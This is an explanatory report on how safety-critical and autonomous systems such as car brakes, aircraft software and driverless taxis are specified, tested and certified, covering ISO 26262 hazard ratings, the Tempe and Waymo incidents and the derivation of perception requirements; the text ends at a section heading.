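# Engineering trustworthy autonomous systems: requirements, design, testing and certification where established methods fall short

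## How are safety-critical systems engineered and certified today?

A safety-critical system, such as a car's brakes or an airliner's flight controls, is one whose failure can injure or kill people. Engineers develop these systems under published standards, which set out how to search for dangers, turn them into requirements and show that the finished product meets those requirements. An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides and acts with little or no human supervision. Examples include a driverless taxi and a drone that inspects a mine and flies itself home when it loses its radio signal. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026), the report of an international workshop, observes that much of the current work on assuring autonomous systems mirrors the methods for conventional ones, so this section begins with those methods.

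IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the broadest of the standards and applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Developers must identify hazards, give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, and manage the function accordingly from first concept to decommissioning. The 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* lists the standards that apply its principles to particular sectors, including process plants, nuclear power, machinery and cars.

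ISO 26262 is the version of IEC 61508 for cars. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Manufacturers must rate the risk of each hazard and apply safety measures to match, through development, production, operation and service. Both standards are under revision. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 for the third edition of IEC 61508, and ISO has a third edition of ISO 26262 in draft.

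Software for civil aircraft falls under DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA issued in 2011. Developers have to meet a list of objectives for plans, requirements, design, code and verification, and keep the evidence for each. The standard contains little about how to program.

### A car's brakes, from hazard to requirement

*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018) applies the first phase of ISO 26262 to an ordinary car brake for NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The driver's foot puts hydraulic fluid under pressure, and the fluid presses the pads against the wheels. An electronic control module can lower or raise the pressure at individual wheels to provide antilock braking, traction control and stability control. The resulting requirements are illustrative and have no official force, but a manufacturer would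 follow the same steps.

The work starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. Becker and colleagues used two methods. In a hazard and operability study, analysts take each function of the system and ask what happens if it fails or works incorrectly. In systems-theoretic process analysis, they take each command a controller can give and ask whether harm follows if the command is missing, comes too late or lasts too long. For instance, the module should briefly ease the brake pressure on a wheel that starts to lock, but if it keeps doing so after the wheel has stopped slipping, the car may not slow down enough. Becker and colleagues found 159 such unsafe commands with the second method and, using both methods, nine vehicle-level hazards, such as unintended deceleration.

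Each hazard then needs a rating. The analysts drew up 201 driving situations from combinations of speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. They judged each relevant situation on three scales: how badly a crash would hurt people (severity, S0 to S3), how often cars are in that situation (exposure, E0 to E4) and how well those involved could still avoid the harm (controllability, C0 to C3). A lookup table in ISO 26262 converts the three scores into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the most stringent. "QM" means that ordinary quality management is enough. For crashes in the highest severity class, where people may die, the table reads:

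| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

Scores of 3, 4 and 3 add up to 10 and give D, and each point less in any score lowers the level by one until it reaches QM. Losing control of the car's speed while braking hard in heavy traffic at 40 to 100 km/h is rated D, because such braking is common and the driver can do little about the loss of control. A fault that makes the car swing sideways during an emergency swerve at higher speed is just as deadly and just as hard to control, but it is rated B because such swerves are rare. The hazard takes the worst level found in any situation.

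Assigning an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) depends on judgement. When two analysts assessed unintended acceleration during the same high-speed drive, they agreed on severity and exposure but scored controllability differently. Becker and colleagues published the resulting ASIL C with a note that there was no consensus.

The analysts turned the hazards into eight safety goals, each with an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) inherited from the hazards it addresses. Goal 5, rated ASIL D, is to prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all operating conditions.

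### From requirement to code, test and approval

A goal for the whole car is too general to guide the design of a wheel-speed sensor, so Becker and colleagues went through the system part by part to find what could defeat each goal. They found 86 ways components and connected systems could fail and 722 causes of unsafe commands, from electromagnetic interference to flaws in the control algorithm. From these they derived 198 requirements, including 91 for the control module and eight for the wheel-speed sensors. One requires the module to check its communication channels at start-up and to issue no electronic braking command until the check succeeds. If the check fails, the system must enter a safe state, for example by switching off the antilock function, and show the driver an amber warning. It must do so within the time a fault can persist before becoming dangerous.

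Another safe state switches off all the electronics and leaves the driver with the plain hydraulic brake, which is possible only because the pedal still has a hydraulic connection to the wheel brakes. In a dissertation on brakes driven only by electric motors, Schrade found that such a system must itself guarantee low decelerations at ASIL D.

Designers can also split a demanding requirement between redundant parts, so that each part carries a lower safety integrity level than the original goal. ISO calls this ASIL decomposition and allows it only where the parts are sufficiently independent. Two parts fed by the same power cable are not sufficiently independent, because a single break would disable both.

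Becker and colleagues did not go as far as writing code, and they left many limits "to be determined" because a manufacturer can set them only for a concrete design. Engineers set these limits in the later phases of ISO 26262. They restate the start-up check as a technical requirement with named signals and a limit in milliseconds, assign it to a software unit, write the unit, and record the link between requirement and unit in both directions. A reviewer should be able to trace any line of safety-related code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

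ISO arranges development and testing as a V. The left arm runs down from vehicle-level goals to code, and the right arm runs up through tests of single units, assembled systems and finally the vehicle. Each level of testing is matched to the requirements at the same level on the left arm. Verification establishes whether the system meets its requirements. For example, a test might time how fast a module reaches its safe state. Validation establishes whether the requirements are right for the system's use. A trial might show that drivers ignore the module's amber lamp, which would mean the requirement is wrong even though the module meets it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) instead treats verification and validation as one process for gaining confidence that a system is correct relative to its requirements.

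For goal 5, Becker and colleagues proposed a test in which the driver brakes hard on a moderate bend at 100 to 130 km/h while testers inject a fault. They might swap the connections of the left and right wheel-speed sensors, or command the pressure valves to open as faulty software would. The car passes if it detects the fault, still brakes adequately, enters a safe state and alerts the driver. Each injected fault is labelled with the number of a cause in the earlier analysis, so testers can trace a failed test to an unsafe command and its hazard.

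Approval is separate from compliance with ISO 26262, which is voluntary in the United States. Manufacturers there certify their own cars against the federal safety standards. FMVSS 135 limits stopping distances, including when the antilock function, a hydraulic circuit or the brake booster is not working. FMVSS 126 tests stability control with a set steering manoeuvre, on the assumption that the system is working. Neither standard includes a software inspection.

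The manufacturer sets out its fuller reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the brake, the manufacturer might claim that no single electronic fault will leave the driver unable to stop, and include the fault-injection results as part of the evidence.

### Aircraft, and what a higher level costs

AIR6110, a report from the engineering society SAE, uses an airliner's wheel brakes as a worked example of the aviation industry's guidelines for aircraft development and safety assessment. In FBK's *AIR6110*, a joint study by the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Boeing, engineers rebuilt the example with formal methods and compared several designs that meet the same requirements but differ in reliability. *Being correct is not enough* (2021) restates one of those requirements, that the system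 must never brake a wheel inadvertently, in mathematical logic.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) lists the stages of safety assessment in the current SAE guideline, ARP4761A. Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, in which they determine how the loss or malfunction of each function would affect the aircraft and those on board. In the preliminary safety assessment, they examine whether a proposed design can be safe enough and derive requirements for its parts. They check the system as built in the final assessment. Engineers repeat these stages as the design changes.

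Under DO-178C, the severity of the worst outcome a software failure could cause sets the software's level. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to the loss of the aircraft, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, and at the upper levels someone other than the programmer must do much of the checking.

Testing requirements also increase from level C to level A. Suppose that an antilock rule releases pressure if the pilot is braking and the wheel is slipping. At level C, tests must execute every statement, so one test that triggers the release is enough for this rule. At level B, they must also include a case in which the rule as a whole is false. Level A requires three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn, to show that each condition can change the outcome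 by itself. Testing every rule in a flight-control program this way takes a very large effort. An aviation authority, such as the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, then examines the evidence as part of approving the aircraft or equipment, rather than approving the software separately.

Levels work differently for hardware, because engineers can quantify how often it fails. Under IEC 61508, a continuously operating safety function may fail dangerously, on average, less than once in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 and less than once in 100 million hours at SIL 4. These rates suit parts that wear out or break at random. Software flaws are present from the start, so for software the level determines how thoroughly people must specify, review and test the program.

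### Terms for machines that perceive and decide

Two more terms apply mainly to autonomous systems. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables with the help of neural networks, which sort sonar images into regions such as pipe and seabed. Nobody wrote the rule the network uses to distinguish pipe from seabed, which is one reason the conventional process fits such parts badly. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. For a campus shuttle, it might be a few mapped roads, in daylight and dry weather, below 25 km/h.

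Autonomy and learning do not always go together. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues point out in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* that an autopilot can run entirely on written rules, while a recommendation engine uses AI but is not autonomous.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine, while trustworthiness is a property of the machine itself. People can trust a machine more or less than it deserves. A driver may doze off while using a driver-assistance system that needs constant watching, and a passenger may refuse to board a shuttle with an excellent record. Máté and colleagues note that how closely trust follows trustworthiness depends on whether people can assess what the system can do.

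There is much less agreement on what the property consists of. Máté and colleagues gathered 128 works and found no generally accepted list of characteristics, with published schemes ranging from five to more than forty. They attribute the differences to what each author counts as an autonomous system, which aspect of autonomy worries the author most, whose point of view the author takes and how dangerous the application is. Point of view alone changes the list a good deal. In Máté and colleagues' example of a robot vacuum cleaner, users want clean floors and no leaked camera footage and hardly think about electrical safety, while a certification body wants documents on electrical safety.

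Their own proposal has two pillars. Ability means that the system dependably does what it should, and assessability means that the people concerned can check this. Privacy and fairness are deliberately not pillars because they help determine what the system should do. Once a developer adopts them as requirements, meeting them counts as ability. This division is tidy, but it gives a lot of responsibility to whoever writes the requirements, and the model has not yet been validated empirically.

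Chance and colleagues sort the qualities that the literature associates with trustworthiness into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability (how easily a regulator can examine the system) and ethics. They define trustworthiness as the result of an objective assessment against suitable standards, though they found the standards for some qualities, such as fairness, still inadequate. Under another definition, a system is trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good results and reduce potential harm, so two identical robots could differ in trustworthiness if one has a careless operator.

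The international quality model for software, ISO/IEC 25010:2023, has nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety. Farrell and colleagues propose adding seven for autonomous systems: privacy, robustness, sustainability, transparency, respect for social and cultural norms, ethics (grouped with responsibility and accountability), and trustworthiness. They define trustworthiness by respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It is one of sixteen characteristics in their expanded model and overlaps with several others, whereas Chance and colleagues use the word to cover the whole field.

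The most usable definition of trustworthiness for certification is probably the one in the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC TS 5723, which Máté and colleagues quote: "the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It leaves the expectations open, but it makes trustworthiness the degree to which evidence justifies relying on a system. A car's brakes, for example, are trustworthy to the extent that tests show they meet requirements derived from identified hazards, however confident the driver feels.

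## Which assumptions of established engineering fail for autonomous systems?

The analysis of the hydraulic brake relied on assumptions that hardly needed stating. Engineers can describe what a brake should do in terms of pressures and wheel speeds, and they can link each line of its code to a requirement. They know roads well enough to list the situations in which people brake. If each part does what its supplier promised, the whole brake should work. Customers receive the same car that the testers approved, and a driver is there to respond if something goes wrong. Autonomous systems break these assumptions to different extents, depending on how they are built and where they operate.

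### Complete requirements

The requirements for an antilock brake controller can refer directly to the few numbers it receives. For example, the controller must release the brake pressure if the wheel slips by more than a set amount while the driver is braking. A requirement to detect pedestrians cannot be written this way, because a camera delivers millions of pixel values and nobody can say which combinations of them make up a pedestrian. Developers therefore train a neural network on labelled images, using these examples in place of a definition. Anything missing from the examples is also missing from the requirement, and a reviewer cannot find the omission by reading a document.

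An accuracy target fills only part of the gap, because it counts every error equally when some matter far more than others. Farrell and colleagues compare two ways a car could misread a give-way sign. If it takes the sign for a stop sign, it will probably stop needlessly, but if it takes it for a 30 mph sign, it may drive straight into crossing traffic.

It is also hard to specify fully what the machine should do once it has perceived its surroundings. One of the workshop's examples of a property a system might have to learn is to "be polite and let people pass when culturally appropriate". An engineer would have to settle who counts as wanting to pass, how long the machine should wait and which local custom applies. Even for traffic law, which looks more precise, a complete specification would have to cover every exception of the kind drivers routinely make, such as crossing a solid line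 to get round a broken-down lorry.

### Traceable code

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. In April 2021 the committee published a statement of concerns about the current approach to certification. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, summarizes these concerns as three differences between conventional engineering and machine learning. Conventional engineering starts from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, whereas machine learning starts from data. People design conventional software to be readable and auditable, but they cannot directly understand the design of a complex trained model. Engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but they cannot directly trace a trained model's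 low-level design, which the machine develops, to what the function needs.

The gap is easy to miss because a neural network does contain ordinary code. The code multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer, which does the same. A reviewer can trace these lines to a requirement to multiply and add, but the same lines could serve a network that finds pedestrians or one that finds runway edges. The two networks differ in their weights. Training sets all the weights together, and although there may be millions of them, no single one corresponds to "pedestrian in a dark coat".

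The tests that DO-178C prescribes are less informative for neural networks. A network's code has so few branches that a single image may execute nearly every statement. Testers could then meet the level C objective of executing every statement and learn almost nothing about whether the network detects pedestrians. Faults are also repaired differently. Engineers can fix a brake's software by editing the faulty unit, but they usually have to retrain a network, which can change its output on images it used to classify correctly.

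Traceability fails for learned components, but an autonomous system need not have many of them. For example, a drone's routine for flying home after losing its radio signal can consist entirely of traceable code. Farrell and colleagues describe a compromise between decision-making based on explicit rules and symbols, which is often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned components, which usually scale better to complex tasks.

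### A known environment

Becker and colleagues could keep their list of driving situations coarse because the driver interpreted everything else. A brake works the same way whether the dark patch ahead is a shadow or a hole, but an autonomous car has to tell the two apart, so the hazard analysis has to cover anything the car might misread. In an example from Farrell and colleagues, a system might mistake a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road.

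The world can differ from the training data in two ways. Familiar things may appear in an unfamiliar form, such as people carrying umbrellas, or there may be new types of object, such as a new design of road furniture. Developers calculate a system's performance from data they gathered themselves, and there is no guarantee that those data represent the places where the system will operate.

Most developers respond by narrowing the operational design domain. Farrell and colleagues observe that most deployed autonomous systems work under substantial restrictions, and that the clearest successes are in constrained places such as closed factories and warehouses. The restriction largely restores the old assumption there, because the operator controls what comes in. Operators don't have that control on a public road, so a shuttle that runs only on mapped streets in dry weather may still meet a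 burst water main. The shuttle must then detect that it has left its domain, which is another perception task.

### Guarantees that add up

Engineers manage a complex system by dividing it into parts, stating what each part must do and checking the parts separately. Suppose a car's planning software guarantees that the car will never hit a pedestrian whom the perception software reports in time. The perception software would then have to guarantee that it reports every pedestrian in time, but its developers can offer only a success rate on a set of test images. The planner's guarantee therefore depends on timely reports that no other part of the car guarantees.

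The success rate is also hard to convert into a figure for the whole car. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in 1% of images, and the car is in danger only if the network misses the same person in ten images in a row. If the misses were independent, that would happen once in 10²⁰ sequences, but they are not, because an umbrella that hides a person in the first image probably still hides that person in the tenth. In the worst case, all ten misses occur together and the rate is one in a hundred. The test result alone does not show where the true rate lies between these extremes.

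ISO 26262 expects redundant parts to be sufficiently independent, but redundant networks can share a weakness. Two networks trained on the same recordings may fail on the same pedestrian even if they run on separate computers with separate power supplies.

Farrell and colleagues call preserving system-level properties during integration "a significant and largely unsolved challenge". They note that different teams often develop the platform, sensors, AI components and controls independently, which makes unexpected interactions more likely. They also write that the least reliable component heavily influences the reliability of the whole system. This may be too optimistic, because a system can fail even when every component meets its own specification.

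### A product that stays as approved

Approval applies to a particular design, and repeating the safety assessment after each change is practical if changes are rare and small. But a robotaxi developer may update the whole fleet's software many times a year, and each retrained network may behave differently in ways that engineers cannot identify from a list of code changes.

Some systems could also keep learning in service, so that two copies of the same product come to behave differently. The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's draft standard avoids this problem by covering only models that do not adapt after training. But a fixed model can still become outdated. Farrell and colleagues point out that a system may encounter conditions its developers did not envisage, which can invalidate earlier verification results, and that laws and cultural attitudes to autonomous systems may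 change after approval. The requirements can therefore become outdated even if the product does not change.

### A person who can take over

The final fallback for a car's brakes is plain hydraulics, which works only if a driver presses the pedal. A driverless car has no one to do this, so its steering and braking must keep working after a fault for at least as long as it takes to reach a safe place. Stopping at once in a fast lane may be the most dangerous option.

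Risk ratings in ISO 26262 also depend on the driver. A potentially fatal fault that can occur in everyday driving (S3, E4) is rated ASIL B if drivers can easily control it (C1). Without a driver, the same fault moves to C3 and ASIL D unless other road users can avoid the harm. Removing the driver therefore makes the requirements stricter for much of the car, including parts that have nothing to do with perception.

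Many systems keep a human supervisor as a fallback, but a person who has watched a machine work well for hours tends to stop watching closely. The supervisor can also have little time to react, since a car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second. One group at the workshop scored the case studies from 0 to 5 on how quickly a person would have to take over, and the scores ranged from 1 or 2 up to 5. The group calls the scores subjective, but the spread suggests that the time available to intervene differs widely between systems. Remote supervision also depends on a working radio link, and a drone in a mine may need help most when that link has failed.

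### The wider catalogue, and the question of knowledge

Farrell and colleagues drew up their catalogue of challenges at a workshop with 30 participants in June 2024. Besides the problems above, the catalogue includes several about evidence. Engineers may have a proof about a model, simulation results and a few physical trials, but they have no settled method for combining these into one level of confidence. They may not even be sure that the different techniques checked the same property. Simulated results may not carry over to hardware. Software that monitors a system in operation has to be expressive enough to catch real problems and still run fast enough.

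Other entries concern the people who deal with the system. Investigators need to trace an action to the component that caused it, and users need to predict what the machine will do next. Regulators have to apply standards that do not suit adaptive or learning systems. The catalogue also lists the pitfall of making a system safe by restricting it until it is no longer meaningfully autonomous.

The catalogue is better evidence of what specialists find hard than of what causes accidents. Nearly all its contributors work at universities or research institutes, many of them on formal methods, and it does not rank the challenges or record how often each one leads to a failure in practice.

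More fundamentally, Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an autonomous agent, unlike a traditional system, cannot be judged by its behaviour alone. He models an agent as a set of cognitive functions, such as perception and decision-making, organised around a long-term memory that stores its knowledge. The agent only partly controls its surroundings, and it has to pursue both goals that must hold at all times, such as avoiding collisions, and goals that end once achieved, such as parking. Its trustworthiness then includes cognitive properties, which depend on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions. Sifakis objects that current methods assess these properties mainly through behaviour, although trustworthy agency also requires intentional action and the ability to understand and take account of norms.

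The argument matters in practice for situations that tests don't cover. Two cars might both stop at every roadworks site on a test route, one because its software recognises cones and workers and the other because its map marks the sites. Their test results are identical, but only the first car is likely to stop at a site that crews set up an hour ago. An assessor who knows how each car reached its decision can tell which results will carry over to new places.

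A sceptic could reply that this is still a difference in behaviour, since a test at an unmapped site would reveal it. On that view, inspecting how a system uses its knowledge helps assessors choose better tests but is not a separate requirement for trustworthiness. Assessors also lack the means to carry out the inspection Sifakis asks for. He complains that published guidelines demand cognitive properties without providing technical methods to implement and validate them. A car's neural networks are the hardest part to inspect.

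### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in its 2019 report.

The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then reclassified her several times, switching between a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". After each switch it no longer used her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. A one-second delay then began, which Uber had added to prevent false alarms from triggering needless emergency manoeuvres. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded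 an alert and began to slow the car.

Several of the assumptions failed together. The requirements were incomplete, since the design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The parts also combined badly, because uncertainty in the classifier erased information that the prediction software needed. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, which left the operator as the last protection. The previous autumn, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against the complacency that automation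 produces.

Traceability, by contrast, held up fairly well. Investigators could identify and describe the one-second delay and the treatment of pedestrians away from crosswalks as design choices. The environment was also ordinary, because people cross roads at night everywhere. Engineers could have used a hazard analysis of the type in ISO 26262 to examine what happens if the braking command comes a second too late.

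### Closed freeway lanes, 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In April and May 2026, some of its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones. The company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo had already paused freeway rides, and it gradually resumed them from late July after making corrections.

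The incursions continued on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The next day another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes the DMV as saying that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety due to recurring incursions" into active construction zones. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide.

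A new recall covered 4,488 Waymo vehicles. According to the recall documents, eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix and was keeping the cars off freeways instead. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with eleven in six weeks after an earlier recall for much the same problem.

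The requirement "Do not enter a closed lane" is easy to write, but it is hard to specify what a closed lane looks like, because crews use cones, signs and parked trucks in many arrangements. During a police traffic break, the lanes ahead may be physically open, and officers signal the closure by how they drive. The assumption of a known environment also fails, since a freeway that was open in the afternoon can be a construction site at night. Remote staff can help a Waymo car in difficulty, but a closure that the car's software has not detected will not prompt a call to them.

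Frequent change had both good and bad effects. Waymo issued a second recall on the same day, for cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and software had helped it solve one of the two problems before it filed the recall notice. But the changes it made after May did not keep its cars out of construction zones. Frequent change also makes Waymo's favourable crash record, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles, harder to interpret. In an interview for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT cautioned that the software and vehicles are constantly changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the miles.

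The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before they return. Its order in effect narrowed the operational design domain but did not affect rides on city streets. It is unclear from the incidents alone whether perception, mapping or planning was at fault, so they provide little evidence about traceability or how well the parts fit together.

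### Differences in kind and in degree

Farrell and colleagues concede that many of the issues they discuss also affect conventional systems, and that some match long-standing principles of systems engineering. They think these issues become more pressing when a machine makes decisions with little or no human oversight. But if the problems are old, applying existing methods more carefully may be enough. This is a serious objection, though it holds better for some of the assumptions than for others.

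| Assumption | Precedent in conventional systems | How autonomous systems differ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete requirements | A warning lamp meets its specification, but drivers ignore it | In kind for perception, in degree for most other functions |
| Traceable code | Old code without documentation | In kind, but only for learned components |
| Known environment | Ice on roads, birds near airports | In degree |
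| Guarantees that add up | Two control functions interfere with each other | In degree, though a learned component offers no firm guarantee to start from |
| Product stays as approved | Recalls and software updates | In degree, or in kind if the system learns in service |
| Person can take over | Pilots who stop monitoring an autopilot | In degree with a supervisor; without one, the open environment makes the difference |

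The two clearest differences in kind come from machine learning. However much time and money they had, engineers could not write a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels or give a reason for each weight in a network. With enough of both, they could complete the specification of a brake or document an old program line by line, because people wrote the program for reasons that other people can recover.

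Driverless metro trains have carried passengers for decades, so the absence of a driver is not in itself a difference in kind. Metro engineers could manage without drivers because they controlled the track and because stopping the train is nearly always safe. A driverless car has neither advantage. The combination of no driver and an environment that nobody controls is new, and methods that deal with only one of the two will not be enough.

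The Tempe crash mostly supports the objection under this division. Its main causes were a neglected hazard analysis, a poorly supervised operator and a design that relied on her. Safety engineers understood all of these problems well before 2018. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes fits the objection less well. The company knew about the hazard, had recalled its fleet because of it and had changed the software, but its cars still drove into construction zones.

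## How can requirements be written for a machine that must perceive the world?

Engineers can specify how far away, in what conditions and how reliably a car must detect a pedestrian, even though they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The requirement "detect pedestrians" leaves all of this open. A car travelling at 50 km/h that first detects someone five metres ahead will hit them, but no test can show that it violated the requirement, because it did detect the person.

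Developers often use training scores as requirements. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) notes that machine-learning applications often have optimisation and efficiency measures instead of requirements tied to stakeholders' needs. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that existing metrics also ignore how critical each object is.

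### From an instruction to a testable requirement

The range at which a car must detect a pedestrian follows from its stopping distance. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres every second. If its computers and brakes need half a second to respond and it then decelerates at 6 m/s², it stops in 23 metres. With a margin of 3 metres, the perception software has to confirm a pedestrian by 26 metres. Confirmation takes several images, and if developers allow one second for it, the software has to start recognising people at 40 metres. On a wet road, where the car may manage only 4 m/s², the same calculation gives 48 metres.

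No camera can see a child behind a parked van at 40 metres, so the perception requirement can cover only people in view. A separate requirement has to specify that the planning software slows the car beside parked vehicles.

The requirement must also name the conditions that make people hard to detect. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, lists low light, vehicles that hide part of a person, small or distant people, motion blur, glare and dense crowds. For each condition, the paper gives a signal that a program can compute, such as the proportion of dark pixels or the height of the box around a person, so testers can sort large sets of images automatically.

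The limit on misses should apply separately in each condition, because an average can hide a bad result. Suppose 95% of encounters with pedestrians happen by day, and the system misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day but 4% at night. The overall miss rate is just under 0.3%, which looks respectable even though the system misses pedestrians 40 times as often at night.

The miss rate should count encounters rather than images, since one missed image seldom matters if the next one succeeds. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, shows how to derive a rate from a target for the whole vehicle. Many perception errors do no harm, for instance because the car is far enough from everything else. In the paper's highway example, only 19.9% of severe perception errors can cause the vehicle to fail, so perception can be allowed to fail about five times as often as the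 vehicle. The calculation assumes that misses do not depend on speed, which may not be quite true in practice.

With an invented limit of 1 in 10,000, the requirement might now read:

> In daylight on dry roads, at up to 50 km/h, the perception system shall confirm every pedestrian in or moving towards the car's path before the distance falls to 26 metres. This applies to pedestrians who are at least half visible from 40 metres onwards. The system may fail in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, and this limit applies separately to low sun, to crowds and to people under 1.4 metres tall.

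Testers can use this text to fail a car, but it covers only one kind of error. The other kinds have different consequences and need different limits.

| Error | Likely consequence | Suitable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The car hits the pedestrian without braking | Failures per encounter |
| Late confirmation | At 15 metres instead of 26, the car still hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h | Distance by which confirmation must come |
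| False alarm | Sudden braking, and perhaps a crash from behind | Events per 1,000 km |
| Wrong class | The software predicts the wrong path, as it did in Tempe | Changes of class per encounter |

Developers have to set the limits on missed detections and false alarms together, because a detector that reports a pedestrian in every image never misses one but would make the car unusable.

### Why misses in successive images cannot be multiplied

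A network processes single images, so its developers also want a failure limit per image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for an aircraft system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect no-entry signs during taxiing and warn the crew. The safety assessment rates a failure of the warning as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. According to a fault tree, which breaks a system failure down into combinations of component failures, the network may miss a sign in 4 of 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to a target of 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.

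An aircraft at 30 knots needs about 66 metres to stop if the pilot takes three seconds to react, and the system has to work from 85 metres. That leaves roughly 1.2 seconds, in which the network examines 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses 7 or more. If each image has the same miss probability *p* and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is

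P(fail) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 7 to 12,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. A miss rate of 0.124 per image just meets the target. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 1 failure in 20,000.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of the same sign are not independent, like those of the pedestrian with the umbrella. The table compares three imaginary networks that each miss 10% of images overall.

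| How the misses are distributed | Signs the system fails to confirm |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 20,000 |
| 90% of images in 1% of encounters, about 9% of images in the rest | 1 in 100 |
| Every image in 10% of encounters, none in the rest | 1 in 10 |

All three networks meet the per-image limit. The second exceeds the target of 1 in 5,000 by a factor of 50, and the third by a factor of 500.

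Pai says that the formula serves only to set requirements, and that testers must verify them on realistic image sequences, including the requirement for the whole taxi operation. This division is reasonable, but it means that a network's miss rate per image is not by itself evidence that the system is safe. The derivation also omits false alarms, which Pai says makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

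Dependence between images also increases the amount of test data needed. Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent images to show that the measured error rate is within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Twelve successive images of one sign are not independent, so they count as fewer than twelve toward that total.

Whether errors repeat depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle. If rain causes the errors, they may be independent of one another, but if the other vehicle's reflective paint causes them, they will recur in every image.

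Limiting the length of gaps in detection deals with the problem more directly. In the simulations of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the overall detection rate helped a car following another vehicle avoid collisions, but only up to a rate of about 75%. The length of the intervals without any detection had a much larger effect. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines the case of a stopped car ahead. The tracking software, which remembers objects between images, drops the stopped car after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more lead to a crash. A requirement for that system could therefore limit how often nine consecutive misses occur.

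### People as the yardstick

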